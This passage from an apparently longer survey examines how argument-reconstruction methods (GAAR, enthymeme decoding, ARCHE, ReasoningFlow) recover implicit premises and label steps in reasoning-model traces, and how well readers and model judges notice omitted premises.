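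The validity figures also need care, because GAAR's 100% comes from the check inside its own loop, where the prompt tells the model to add any missing premises the proof needs. The evaluation prompt for plain prompting forbids adding anything, so GAAR's arguments have been repaired until they passed, while the ones they are compared with have not been repaired at all. The 100% also presumably excludes formal fallacies, which GAAR deliberately leaves invalid.

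The two prompts for judging fidelity differ in a similar way. The judge inside the loop is instructed to be charitable, whereas the judge in the evaluation is instructed to penalize a reconstruction that fills a gap the writer left open. The stricter standard is the right one for an audit, but GAAR's output has passed only the charitable one.

An experiment with a small model suggests how far validity and fidelity can diverge. Qwen3-8B wrote valid reconstructions 95.0% of the time after training on Arguinas, compared with 25.8% without the training. Yet the stricter judge preferred the untrained model's version in 64.0% of the comparisons that had a winner. One plausible explanation is that the untrained model did not fill the gaps in the original arguments.

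Human checks support some of these numbers. An expert reviewed 209 translations from English into logic and accepted 99.0% of them. If each translation was a single statement, an argument with eight premises and a conclusion would still have about a one in twelve chance of containing a mistranslation. An expert also reviewed 120 of the judge's fidelity decisions and agreed with 89.2%. That agreement is high enough to trust the large gap between GAAR and AAR, but not a gap of one or two points. The paper mentions only "a human expert" for each check, so we don't know whether two experts would have agreed. It also says the expert assessed the model's decisions, which makes agreement more likely than if the expert had chosen a winner without seeing them.

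### A premise that makes anything valid

GAAR can give almost every argument a valid form because its templates allow a connecting premise of the form "If these premises are true, then the conclusion is true." For induction, the template lists the evidence and adds that if all the evidence is true, so is the generalization. A connecting premise can make any argument valid. For example, "Paris is in France, so the load is safe" becomes valid with the premise "if Paris is in France, the load is safe".

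So if a solver finds the argument valid, that shows very little about the original reasoning. In the beam argument, a connecting premise would be "If the load weighs 11,772 N and the beam's rating is 10,000 N, the load is unsafe." Adding it makes the argument valid, but it doesn't prompt the reader to ask how many beams there are, as the premise "one beam carries the whole load" does.

Adding a connecting premise can turn a formal fallacy into a valid argument. One argument in Arguinas has the premises that cultures would disagree widely about morality if there were no objective moral absolutes, and that they do disagree widely. It concludes that there are no such absolutes. GAAR detects the fallacy and leaves the argument invalid. If the detection stage had missed it, the engine could have added "if cultures disagree widely, there are no moral absolutes" and passed the result as valid. A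 language model's initial check for fallacies therefore determines whether the reader sees an invalid step or a debatable premise.

The philosopher Trudy Govier set out the general objection to this method in *The Problem of Missing Premises*. If analysts make every argument valid before assessing it, they can no longer use logic to tell good arguments from bad ones and can only criticize the premises. An added premise that merely connects the stated premises to the conclusion repeats the inference, so anyone who can judge whether it is true could have judged the original argument without it. A more general added premise gives the critic something new to test, but the writer may never have believed it.

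This dilemma arises in GAAR's loop. Its first attempt at the abortion argument contained a general rule: if two practices both prevent the development of a potential human being and we allow one, we should allow the other. A reader can test that rule on forced sterilization, which also prevents the development of potential human beings. Few people would conclude that we should allow it because we accept contraception. The judge reasonably rejected the rule as broader than the writer intended. The narrower version that replaced it is more faithful, but it is less useful for finding the flaw because it applies only to contraception and abortion, so a reader can't test it on a third case.

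Avoiding both kinds of premise can make the list long. Govier tried to make a two-step argument about common sense in Voltaire's time valid by adding only specific, plausible premises, and estimated that it would need seven or more. Most of them were too obvious to be worth checking.

### The case for making arguments valid anyway

Some informal logicians defend this practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* describes natural language deductivism, the view that an analyst should read every argument as an attempt at a valid one and then assess how credible its premises are. For example, suppose someone has met many French people, all fastidious about their appearance, and concludes that the French are fastidious. A deductivist adds the premise that the French in general share the attitude of those the speaker has met. The conclusion is then as credible as the premises,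 and people can discuss whether the sample is representative by discussing the added premise. The analyst also doesn't have to decide whether the argument was inductive, abductive or something else, which is often unclear in ordinary prose.

Some evidence suggests that single premises are easier to judge than whole arguments. In *ReviewScore*, human annotators tended to disagree about criticisms that mixed true and false premises or rested on an unstated false premise. Four language models also agreed with the human ratings more closely on single premises (kappa 0.19 to 0.39) than on whole criticisms (0.09 to 0.18), though agreement was weak in both cases. The comparison is slightly uneven because annotators skipped the premises of any reconstruction they had rated below 4 for fidelity. It also measures how well models match people, so it doesn't show whether people find more errors when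 they judge premises separately.

Many of the connecting premises in the same study were trivially true, so the study let annotators mark such premises as trivial, and one of its two scoring methods gave them no weight. This saves effort but is risky in an audit, because people can mark a premise as trivial when it needs checking, as most people would have done with "one beam carries the whole load".

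David Godden's reply to the deductivists, *Deductivism as an interpretative strategy*, proposes a more limited rule. An analyst may reconstruct an argument as deductive only if the arguer is aiming at that standard, or ought to be. This rule suits traces fairly well, because the task often determines what the standard ought to be. A proof or a calculation should be valid, so a step that needs a connecting premise is a warning sign. But an inference in a software diagnosis, such as "The last three failures were in the parser, so this one probably is too", isn't meant to be valid, and turning it into a deduction overstates the model's confidence.

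A connecting premise gives an auditor a place to record a doubt about an inference. But it also makes a doubtful step look like one more factual claim in an argument that a solver has certified as valid. The display can avoid much of this problem by marking connecting premises and reporting whether the argument was valid before the engine added them. An auditor can then treat each connecting premise as an open question and ask what more specific fact would make it true. A solver alone can't find that fact or choose between rival candidates.

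### From debate arguments to traces

The arguments in Arguinas average about 270 words, and their reconstructions have about eight premises each. By GPT-5.2's count, 41% of those premises are implicit, so even for a short text a reader has to check several statements the writer never made. Ryu and colleagues built the collection mainly to train models, and smaller models trained on it generally did better on seven tests of reasoning about arguments. None of the source texts is a reasoning model's trace.

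Traces differ from newspaper columns in more than length. GAAR's prompt supplies a debate topic and asks the model to choose a side, which suits a column that defends one position throughout. But a trace can change its answer partway, which causes problems for a solver. Suppose both masses in the beam trace, 120 kg and 1,200 kg, became premises, along with the fact that a load has only one mass. These premises can't all be true, so by the definition of validity every conclusion would follow from them, including both "safe" and "unsafe".

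GAAR's published code would report an argument with contradictory premises as valid, because it checks whether the premises can all be true while the conclusion is false but never checks whether the premises can all be true together. The pruning stage wouldn't help, because the contradictory premises would count as a minimal proof. The fidelity judge might notice the problem, but its instructions don't mention contradictions. The steps that the model abandoned therefore have to be separated from the steps it still relied on at the end before a solver's verdict on a trace is informative.

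## Premises left unstated: recovering them and noticing that they are gone

A solver can show that a conclusion doesn't follow from the stated premises, but many different statements would close the gap, and logic alone can't choose between them. An auditor who sees only one candidate won't check the others. *Implicit Premise Generation with Discourse-aware Commonsense Knowledge Models* (Chakrabarty, Trivedi and Muresan, 2021) uses the example of an argument that vaccination should be mandatory for all children because vaccinations save lives. The missing premise might be that the state should require anything that saves lives, which would also justify compulsory exercise. Or it might be that the state should require a life-saving treatment when too few people choose it, in which case the auditor needs to find out how many people do.

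### What makes one filling better than another

The logical account of enthymemes treats filling a gap as a search. In Black and Hunter's *A Relevance-theoretic Framework for Constructing and Deconstructing Enthymemes* (2012) and several related papers, the search starts from background knowledge written as formulas and looks for formulas that entail the claim when combined with the stated premises. Hunter explains in *Understanding Enthymemes in Deductive Argumentation Using Semantic Distance Measures* that such a search is reasonable because a person who presents an enthymeme expects the recipient to be able to identify what is missing.

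That expectation suits two people who share a lot of background knowledge, but it suits a trace less well. The text of a trace looks the same whether a premise is missing because it was too obvious to write down or because nothing in the model's computation corresponded to it.

Ben-Naim, David and Hunter (2024), in *An Axiomatic Study of the Evaluation of Enthymeme Decoding*, object that these searches can return many candidates with no means of comparing them. They propose seven criteria, six of which fit under four headings:

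- **Sufficiency.** The claim should follow once the premise is in place.
- **Plausibility to the author.** The filled-in argument should be consistent, preferably with everything the author said, and should support the claim about as confidently as the author stated it.
- **Relevance.** It should keep the author's claim and reuse the author's own premises, with as little new material as possible.
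- **Minimality.** It should contain nothing that the claim doesn't need.

The seventh criterion, granularity, depends on the reader. Some readers want one broad premise and others want every small step, and no single measure can strictly reward both.

The criteria can conflict. In the paper's running example, an author says that Bob is wealthy, is a researcher, makes people happy and seems to be loved, and concludes that Bob is happy. The unstated premise could be that researchers are generally happy, or that giving and receiving love often makes people happy. A third candidate is that Bob is happy because of the wealth, and that Bob is not a researcher. The second part contradicts the author and isn't needed for the conclusion.

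The second filling scores higher on similarity (0.84 against 0.67 on one of the measures) because it uses two of the author's reasons and the first uses only one. But each statement also has a confidence score, and a conclusion gets the score of its weakest premise. The argument from love supports "Bob is happy" with a confidence of 0.8, while the author claimed only 0.7, so the strictest measure of sufficiency gives that argument zero. The argument from research supports the conclusion at exactly 0.7 and gets the full score. Most readers would probably still think that the author had love in mind.

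None of the criteria can establish what the author had in mind. According to *Enthymemes* (2010), theorists widely hold that the restored statements should fix what was wrong with the argument. The same paper cites earlier work by Paglieri and Woods that gave more weight to parsimony and less to charity. Parsimony is also the safer guide in an audit.

### From choosing a premise to writing one

Early systems chose the missing premise from two options. For *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), Habernal and colleagues collected about 2,000 arguments from news comments and gave each one two possible warrants, similar in wording but leading to opposite claims. The language model BERT did surprisingly well at picking the right one. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019) then showed that superficial cues, especially the word "not", accounted for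 its entire success. It also introduced a version of the data in which the cues appear equally often in right and wrong answers.

Chakrabarty and colleagues had a model write the missing premise instead. Crowdworkers judged between 38% and 66% of the results plausible, depending on the model and the source of the arguments. For the vaccination argument, the best version wrote that vaccinations are the best way to prevent childhood diseases. This is relevant and most readers would accept it, but it doesn't address what should be mandatory, so the argument is still missing a step.

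A system also has to notice that there is a gap. In *Mind the Gap*, Stahl, Chen and colleagues (2023) deleted important sentences from essays by learners of English and trained a model to detect whether a marked position had lost one. It was right 72% of the time, compared with 53% for always answering no, and its F1 was 0.68. People also compared 200 of the shortened arguments with the originals. They judged that the deletion left the conclusion less adequately supported in 61% of cases, made no difference in 29% and improved the argument in 10%, so a missing sentence is not always a missing premise.

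### Testing a proposed premise with logic

*Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (Feng and Hunter, 2026) combines a language model with a solver. The model, DeepSeek v3.2, receives a premise and a claim and writes one, two or three short statements that lead from the premise to the claim. It also writes an unhelpful chain of the same length, which leads to something neutral towards the claim or opposed to it.

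A parser then turns each sentence into an abstract meaning representation, a graph of who does what to whom. For "The boy does not want to go", the graph has a node for wanting, with the boy as its subject and a negated "go" as its object. The notation leaves out tenses, articles and the difference between singular and plural. "The beam carries the load" and "the beams carry the load" would therefore get the same graph, although that difference decided whether the beam in the earlier example was safe.

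Next, a program converts each graph into propositional logic, which joins simple statements with words such as "and" and "not". The sentence about the boy becomes:

arg0(want, boy) ∧ ¬(arg1(want, go) ∧ arg0(go, boy))

Here "arg0" marks the subject of an action and "arg1" its object. The formula reads roughly "the boy wants something, and it is not the case that the thing wanted is for the boy to go".

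Premises and claims rarely use the same words, so the system accepts approximate matches. It compares the phrases behind each pair of simple statements and treats the statements as the same if the similarity exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, "a tiger is walking" and "a tiger is moving" count as the same because they score 0.85. A second model detects contradictions and treats "the tiger is sleeping" as the negation of "the tiger is walking". The solver then checks whether the claim follows from the premises.

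Whether a claim follows depends mostly on the matching, because the formulas contain only "and" and "not". A claim generally follows when each of its parts resembles something in the premises, so an added premise can help by supplying similar wording, even if it gives no good reason for the claim.

Feng and Hunter tested the system on the arguments from news comments and on a collection of short stories. One story begins by saying that Jane taught piano and ends with her spending the morning with coffee and a book. The helpful premise is that no student had a lesson that day, and the unhelpful one is that two students arrived early. In the table, "proved" is the share of 250 claims that the system judged to follow, either with a helpful premise or with none. The F1 scores measure how well it recognized that claims follow with helpful premises and don't follow with unhelpful ones.

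| Added premises | Stories: proved | Stories: F1, helpful | Stories: F1, unhelpful | Comments: proved | Comments: F1, helpful | Comments: F1, unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | – | – | 27.6% | – | – |
| The dataset's own | 52.0% | 0.46 | 0.67 | 29.2% | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| One, generated | 62.4% | 0.57 | 0.72 | 48.0% | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Two, generated | 66.0% | 0.66 | 0.74 | 49.6% | 0.52 | 0.70 |
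| Three, generated | 71.6% | 0.67 | 0.75 | 56.0% | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The scores rise with the number of premises but remain low. The test had equal numbers of helpful and unhelpful cases, so always answering "follows" would get an F1 of 0.67 on the helpful ones, and always answering "doesn't follow" would get 0.67 on the unhelpful ones. The system never beats 0.67 on the helpful cases and beats it by at most 0.08 on the unhelpful ones. Each F1 is also the best from a range of thresholds tried on the same data.

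The first row matters most for an audit. With nothing added, the system classified half of the story endings as following from the openings. It would have missed the gaps in all of those stories if it had been used to detect them.

In the second row, the dataset's own premises, which are the correct answers, raised the share of proved claims by only about two points, while generated premises raised it by up to 28 points. This is probably because the prompt asks for a chain that ends at the claim, which makes the wording of the generated premises closer to the claim's. Feng and Hunter say they tested how the system classifies fixed candidates, not unrestricted generation.

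### From single inferences to argument graphs

*Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (Feng and Hunter, 2026) applies the method to the links in whole graphs. The test used 420 pairs of segments from a corpus of 112 short texts in which experts had marked which segments support or attack which. The pairs were divided equally between support, attack and no relation, so guessing would be right a third of the time. The system was right 42.6% of the time with no added premises, about 51.2% with one and 55.5% with four, and did slightly worse with five.

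DeepSeek wrote the premises with each pair already labelled as a support or an attack, so these figures don't show that the system can discover relations. It wrote no premises for unrelated pairs. Even with this help, the system recovered only about half of the support links and half of the attacks. It also labelled undercuts as contradictions, although an undercut need not contradict any statement.

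One of the paper's examples shows how longer chains can drift from the text. The writer claims that landfills are a bad way to handle trash because they produce a lot of odor. When the model added one premise, it wrote that odor is a negative environmental impact. When it wrote a longer chain, it went from odor to poor decomposition, harmful gases, polluted air, damage to health and inadequate waste management, which turned a complaint about smell into one about public health. Longer chains generally scored higher, but in this example the single added premise is much closer to what the writer said.

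Filling each gap separately can also make an argument map inconsistent, since a premise that completes one argument may contradict another argument. In *A Logic-Based Framework for Decoding Enthymemes in Argument Maps*, David and Hunter (2025) therefore fill all the gaps in a map together, as an optimization problem, so that the support and attack links still hold. Ben-Naim, David and Hunter (2026) add, in *Elucidating Arguments Maps in Propositional Logic*, that recovering the implicit parts may require editing the explicit ones. An auditor would need to see those edits as clearly as the additions.

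### Reasoning chains in scientific papers

A scientific introduction is closer to a long trace than a news comment is, because it builds up to a research idea over many steps. *ARCHE* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025; published at AAAI 2026) asked ten language models to extract that reasoning from the introductions of 70 *Nature Communications* articles. The introductions averaged 31 sentences, and the models also received statements taken from the abstracts of the cited papers.

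Each model had to produce a tree that ends in the paper's central idea. Every node has a three-number code that points to a sentence, a statement within a sentence or a cited abstract. The code (0,0,0) marks anything the model added, such as an implicit premise or an intermediate step. An auditor could use this code to separate statements in the text from the model's additions.

The tree also labels each inference as deduction, induction or abduction, and each kind has its own pair of premise types. A deduction, for example, needs one general rule and one case that falls under it. A program checks the structure and returns faulty trees to the model for correction.

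The benchmark has two measures. Reasoning edge accuracy is the share of steps that have the right format and whose conclusions follow from their premises, according to a majority of three language models. Entity coverage is the share of the paper's key concepts that appear in those correct steps. Across the ten models, accuracy averaged 28.3% and coverage 51.4%. The table shows five of the models.

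| Model | Edge accuracy | Entity coverage | Steps per tree | Valid steps per tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with thinking | 41.4% | 54.1% | 13.2 | 5.3 |
| o3 | 35.6% | 60.5% | 11.7 | 4.9 |
| Claude Opus 4, with thinking | 24.2% | 69.7% | 11.0 | 3.3 |
| Grok 4 | 22.2% | 61.7% | 20.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o | 15.8% | 24.3% | 9.2 | 1.2 |

The model with the best coverage got three in four steps wrong, and the most accurate model covered less. Grok 4 wrote the longest trees but had no more valid steps than o3. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do much better.

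Formatting errors account for much of the low accuracy. When Li, Liu and colleagues counted only steps in the correct format, Grok 3 was right on 74% to 87% of them, depending on the type of inference. Its overall score was 33.1%, so more than half of its steps probably broke the format rules. An auditor doesn't need every conclusion to rest on a prescribed pair of premises. The judges' votes matched human annotations more than 88% of the time, but two of the judges, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also being tested.

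Neither measure tests whether the scientists assumed the added premises. A step counts as valid if its conclusion follows, so a model could raise its score by adding connecting premises. The prompt told the models that more nodes would mean a higher score. One tree, which the researchers present as a bad example, has a node for the claim that capturing carbon dioxide from the air is costly and uses a lot of energy. The node's code marks it as added, but another node in the tree has the same content and cites a sentence in the paper, so labels for added material need to be checked too.

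### How often readers notice that something is missing

Software that recovers missing premises would matter less if readers noticed the gaps themselves. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether 800 online workers would notice them. Each worker saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, a chain of reasoning about it and a verdict on whether the conduct was morally acceptable. The scenarios came from a benchmark, and half of the verdicts matched its labels.

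The researchers began with chains that a language model had written and two annotators had checked. They left some unchanged and put one error into each of the others. To create an omission, they removed a sentence that the verdict depended on and edited the surrounding text so that it still read smoothly. To create a contradiction, they reversed a claim so that it conflicted with an earlier one. To create a hallucination, they added a detail that neither the picture nor the description supported.

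The workers said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7. Some people reported errors even in chains without errors, so the figures in the third column have the rate of these false reports subtracted.

| Chain | Reported an error | Above the clean rate | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
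| Clean | 15.5% | – | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 23.9 points | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 53.5 points | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 50.8 points | 3.38 | 2.22 |

By this measure, an omission is less than half as noticeable as either of the other errors. The 23.9 points may overstate how well readers detect omissions, because they answered only yes or no. A reader who felt that a chain was wrong, but couldn't say what was missing, would count as having detected the omission.

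The verdict also affected readers' answers. When the verdict disagreed with the benchmark, 27% of readers reported an error in a clean chain, compared with 4% when it agreed. The margin for omissions was 21 points when the verdict disagreed and 27 when it agreed. Many readers seem to have treated a verdict they disliked as evidence of bad reasoning.

Readers missed an error but still reported high agreement or trust most often when the error was an omission. The paper reports a rate of 27.5% for omissions in its main results and 35% to 42% in its appendix. Both are higher than the rates for contradictions and hallucinations, which are between 9% and 14.5%.

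When chains used confident phrases such as "definitely" and "it is evident that", 40.5% of readers reported an error, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording and 50.4% for hedged wording. Agreement and trust hardly changed. These error-reporting rates appear to include chains without errors, since readers reported errors in about 58% of the flawed ones, so some of the drop could be fewer false alarms. But the effect was strongest for omissions, which suggests that confident wording also makes readers miss real gaps.

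Some readers may have been right not to report a missing step. Park and colleagues suggest that people may treat such a step as too obvious to state, and in the essay study by Stahl and colleagues, 39% of deletions did not weaken the argument. But when two annotators checked a sample of the altered chains for the intended error, they confirmed it in 95.8% of cases. Unlike the workers, they had definitions of the errors, which suggests that people can recognize many omissions once they know what to look for.

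### The same weakness in model judges

Park and colleagues tested six models that can read images on the same task. The models detected 30% to 68% of omissions, 70% to 94% of contradictions and 50% to 88% of hallucinations. In a separate check with five attempts per chain, the judge detected every contradiction on all five attempts, but detected only 42% of the omissions at least once.

How well a model judge detected omissions depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When asked only whether there was a factual or logical error, the judge caught 31% of omissions and wrongly flagged 20% of clean chains, a margin of 11 points. Defining omission, contradiction and hallucination in the prompt raised detection to 79% with no more false alarms, a margin of 59 points. Also telling the judge to look for missing premises raised detection to 90%, but it then wrongly flagged half of the clean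 chains, and the margin fell to 40 points.

The researchers also had a model judge unedited explanations for 200 scenarios, and found that omissions were the most common error for all six models. They report that omissions account for "roughly 56–68% of profiled chains". This is probably the share of errors that were omissions. It can't be the share of all chains for GPT-5.2, because a further check found errors of any kind in only 23.0% of its chains.

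The 23.0% is uncertain. The same judging prompt had flagged errors in 20% of chains that people had checked and found free of errors, so most of the errors it flagged for GPT-5.2 could be false alarms. Human reviewers checked a sample of the labels for unedited chains, with 92% agreement. Omissions are therefore plausibly the most common error, but how often they occur is not well established. The chains were also short explanations of moral verdicts, and a long trace with many calculations might have a different mix of errors.

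### Whether marking a premise helps

An omission leaves the reader without a sentence to object to, unlike a contradiction or a hallucination. Writing down the missing premise and marking it, as with the one about the single beam, would supply that sentence. Lander University uses the example "America is great because she is good", which sounds fine until someone writes out the premise it needs, that all good nations are great. Few readers would accept that premise without question.

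This is a reasonable inference from the experiment by Park and colleagues, but they didn't test it, because they never showed readers a restored premise. They describe their suggestions about prompting people to audit as "design implications rather than validated interventions". Feng and Hunter's studies and *ARCHE* evaluated software and didn't have readers look for errors. A study that displayed reasoning as a graph comes closer to testing it, since its error types include missing steps.

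The gap between 24 and 50 points may lead readers to expect too much. The researchers deleted sentences from chains that annotators had approved, so most of the missing premises were presumably acceptable, and restoring one would complete the argument without giving an auditor anything to object to. A false hidden premise is more dangerous, such as an unstated assumption that one beam carries the whole load, but the experiment did not test that case.

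Readers could also check a hallucinated detail against the picture in front of them. An implicit premise is often about something outside the text, so readers may have no way to check it even when it is clearly marked.

The experiment's materials could support a direct test. One group would see chains with a sentence missing, and another would see the same chains with a marked premise in its place. Some of the restored premises would have to be false, so that the researchers could count both the real errors readers find and the sound premises they wrongly reject.

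### Premises the model never relied on

A system that fills gaps can also supply a premise that had no part in the original reasoning. According to *Project EXPLAINER*, a Université Côte d'Azur research project on enthymemes, current AI systems often miss essential assumptions or invent unfounded ones. Feng and Hunter's first study shows how easily a model can invent a link, since the same prompt made DeepSeek write one chain that led to the claim and another that led away from it. A fluent link between two statements is therefore weak evidence that anyone reasoned that way.

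How much it matters whether the model used a reconstructed premise depends on what the auditor wants to know. Suppose a trace contains the line "The patient takes warfarin, so avoid ibuprofen," and the reconstruction adds that the two drugs together raise the risk of bleeding. That premise is true and supports the advice whether or not the model used it. But if the model had relied on the false premise that ibuprofen stops warfarin from working, the reconstruction would hide that mistake. The advice would still be right, but the auditor would trust the model too much, and the same mistake could lead it to recommend a higher dose of warfarin for another patient.

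A reconstruction can also make the opposite error by adding a false premise that the model never used, which may lead an auditor to reject a good argument. In the landfill example, someone could show that the smell has nothing to do with poor decomposition without affecting the original complaint about odor. Refuting one candidate premise doesn't refute the conclusion, because another candidate might be true and sufficient to support it.

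A display of the reconstructed argument should present an added premise as something the argument needs, if it does, and never as something the model believed. If two premises fill the gap about equally well, the display should show both. A reader who finds that every reasonable candidate is false has a strong objection to the argument as written.

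## Labelling every step of a reasoning model's trace

To reconstruct the argument in a trace, people first have to set aside the steps that the model abandoned. Lee and colleagues published a scheme for this, ReasoningFlow, in June 2026. It gives every step a type and links it to the earlier steps it depends on.

### Why schemes for essays don't fit

Essay schemes lack a category for checks, and they usually produce a tree, in which each statement supports only one other and everything leads to a single main claim. But a model may calculate a force once and use it in three later steps, or give several answers before settling on one. Rhetorical Structure Theory, a widely used scheme for describing how the clauses of a text relate, also builds trees and doesn't allow links to cross. Lee and colleagues estimate that obeying that rule would mean deleting about 43% of the links in their traces.

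Most earlier schemes for traces label whole paragraphs, which is too coarse for a sentence like "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check." That sentence states a result and then a plan, so ReasoningFlow splits it into two steps. A step can have any number of links to other steps, but every link runs from an earlier step to a later one, so the graph has no loops.

### Eight types of step and fourteen kinds of link

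| Type | What the step does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | States what to do next | "Next, convert the rating to newtons." |
| Fact | Brings in outside knowledge | "Gravity accelerates objects at 9.81 m/s²." |
| Reasoning | Derives something new from earlier steps | "So the force is 11,772 N." |
| Restatement | Repeats the question or an earlier step | "The question gives a rating of 10 kN." |
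| Assumption | Supposes something that may be false | "Suppose the load is spread evenly." |
| Example | Gives a case of a general idea | "Take a load of 100 kg." |
| Reflection | Comments on an earlier step | "That seems too high." |
| Conclusion | Answers the question, finally or for the time being | "The load is unsafe." |

A further label, Context, marks the user's own text. The fourteen kinds of link fall into four groups:

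- Five show where a step's content comes from: *infer* (from a premise to a result), *execute* (from a plan to the step that carries it out), *restate*, *elaborate-fact* and *exemplify*.
- Four organize the plans: *proceed* (from whatever prompts a plan to the plan), *verify* (from a step to a plan to check it), *decompose* (from a plan to one of its parts) and *backtrack* (from a plan to an alternative).
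- Three connect a comment to the step it is about: *positive*, *negative* and *uncertain*.
- Two compare statements: *support* (a later step reaches the same result independently) and *attack* (a later step contradicts or corrects an earlier one).

ReasoningFlow uses "support" more narrowly than argument mining does, where the term includes what ReasoningFlow calls *infer*. In ReasoningFlow, a *support* link shows an auditor a second way to reach a result, not a premise.

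A 2025 preview of the scheme by Lee and colleagues gives the main rule for drawing links. A reader should be able to understand and evaluate a step using only the earlier steps linked to it. If several earlier steps contain the same statement, the annotator normally links to the first.

The beam trace from the first section contains a correction, and one reasonable way to label it is:

| Step | Text | Type | Links from earlier text |
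|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need to work out whether the beam can take this load. | Planning | *proceed* from the question |
| 2 | The load is 120 kg. | Restatement | *restate* from the question; *execute* from 1 |
| 3 | 120 × 9.81 is about 1,177 N. | Reasoning | *infer* from 2 |
| 4 | That is far below 10 kN, so it is safe. | Conclusion | *infer* from 3 and the question |
| 5 | Wait, let me look at the question again. | Planning | *verify* from 4 |
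| 6 | The load is 1,200 kg, not 120 kg. | Restatement | *restate* from the question; *execute* from 5; *attack* from 2 |
| 7 | The beam's rating is 10 kN, which is 10,000 N. | Reasoning | *infer* from the question |
| 8 | 1,200 × 9.81 = 11,772 N. | Reasoning | *infer* from 6 |
| 9 | That is over the limit. | Reasoning | *infer* from 7 and 8 |
| 10 | So the answer is: unsafe. | Conclusion | *infer* from 9; *attack* from 4 |

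Step 2 doesn't fit the scheme well. A restatement should follow from the text it repeats, but "120 kg" doesn't follow from "1,200 kg", and the scheme has no label for a misquotation.

The *attack* links run from the mistake to its correction, whereas in an ordinary argument graph the arrow runs from the objection to its target. A program that tried to extract the final argument by following every kind of link backwards from step 10 would therefore collect all ten steps, including the abandoned calculation. Following only *infer* and *restate* links gives steps 6 to 10, the argument that supports the answer.

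The premise that one beam carries the whole load isn't in the table, because ReasoningFlow labels only text in the trace and the model never wrote that premise down.

### How reliable the labels are

Lee and colleagues first annotated 31 traces by hand, about 2,100 steps in total. Two people labelled each trace separately. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.885 for the types of step and 0.919 for the links.

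Outside annotators would probably agree with each other less. The four annotators co-wrote the paper, so they already knew what each label was for. They also all worked from one annotator's segmentation, so they couldn't disagree about where a step began or ended.

The figure for links covers 122,630 possible links, of which probably only 2% or 3% exist. Alpha corrects for the agreement expected if links were scattered at random over a whole trace, but most steps depend on something nearby. Two annotators who linked every step to the one before it would agree perfectly.

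The researchers then used Google's Gemini 3 models to annotate 1,260 traces, which contain about 248,000 steps. Three reasoning models and two ordinary language models had written the traces while working on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and debate topics. The annotating models split each trace into steps and labelled them, then checked each step in turn for incoming links. Annotation cost about $2,600, or roughly $2 a trace.

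Given the human segmentation of the hand-annotated traces, the best models had an F1 of 0.865 for types and 0.646 for links. Differences of interpretation can't explain most of the shortfall on links, because the human annotators agreed with each other at 0.919, while the model agreed with them at 0.677 on the same scale. The stronger model repeatedly failed to respond for 289 of the 1,260 traces, so a weaker model with an F1 of 0.583 identified the links in those.

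A second check gave a much better result. One person corrected the machine's graphs for 30 traces, and the original graphs scored 0.869 for links when compared with the corrected ones. But someone who edits a finished graph is likely to leave doubtful links alone, and Lee and colleagues expect that annotating from scratch would give a lower score.

Even an F1 of 0.869 is low for a long argument. If a machine recovered each link independently with probability 0.87, it would recover every link in a ten-link path only about 25% of the time. With probability 0.65, it would do so about 1% of the time. These figures are rough because real errors aren't independent, F1 is not exactly the chance of finding a link, and a step may connect to the answer by more than one path. Still, an auditor who relies on such a graph to show everything behind an answer should expect gaps.

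### Most errors never reach the answer

Traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B on competition mathematics averaged 456 steps, which would take about 76 minutes to read at ten seconds a step. The links could make that reading easier. A step has only 1.3 to 2.0 incoming links on average, so someone checking one step usually needs to look at only one or two others.

To find out what happens to mistakes, Lee and colleagues had a Gemini model judge whether each reasoning step in the mathematics and science traces was correct. The judge saw the question and earlier steps up to two links away, an approach adapted from an earlier method, PARC. The researchers then traced each flagged error forward through the graph. For the three reasoning models:

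- 79.6% of the errors never connected to the final answer.
- 6.0% fed into an answer that was nevertheless correct.
- 14.4% led to a wrong answer.

These appear to be averages over six combinations of model and task, so a combination with 61 errors counts as much as one with 3,398. Counting all 8,134 errors equally gives about 83%, 6% and 11%.

People reviewed 153 of the labelled errors and judged 61% clearly wrong, 19% somewhat wrong and 20% not wrong at all. Missing links could also make a harmful error look harmless, so the researchers inspected 30 of the errors that seemed not to reach the answer. Only three were cases of a missing link. Most of the others were in approaches the model had dropped or steps it had corrected.

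The main finding also held when a different model annotated the traces. On DeepSeek-R1's mathematics traces, 89.3% of errors were unused with Gemini's annotations and 89.7% with GPT-5.1's. But the share of errors that led to a wrong answer fell from 7.0% with Gemini to 1.1% with GPT-5.1. Auditors most need to find these errors, and the estimate of how many there are depends heavily on which model produced the graph.

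A checker that reports every wrong step will therefore mostly report steps that don't affect the answer. A graph lets an auditor set these aside and start with the steps the answer depends on.

Corrections like the one in the beam trace are common. Traces contained an average of 19.1 checks of an intermediate step and 6.1 checks of a finished answer. In one chemistry trace, the model gave part of a molecule a weight of 16 + 13 = 31, then changed it to 16 + 29 = 45. When a model explicitly corrected a step, the judge rated the new version right 84% of the time and the old version right 64% of the time. So corrections helped on average, but the judge considered most of the corrected steps right to begin with.

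Expressions of doubt also help identify wrong steps. In the mathematics and science traces, 78.1% of steps that drew a positive comment were correct, compared with 66.2% of those that drew an uncertain comment and 45.6% of those that drew a negative one. The judge saw only earlier steps, so the comments can't have influenced it. The size of the effect is less certain, because on DeepSeek-R1's mathematics traces the gap in correctness between steps with positive and negative comments was 29 points with Gemini's annotations and 15 with GPT-5.1's. Comments can't replace checking, since more than a fifth of the steps that drew a positive comment were wrong.

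### What pruning saves and what it hides

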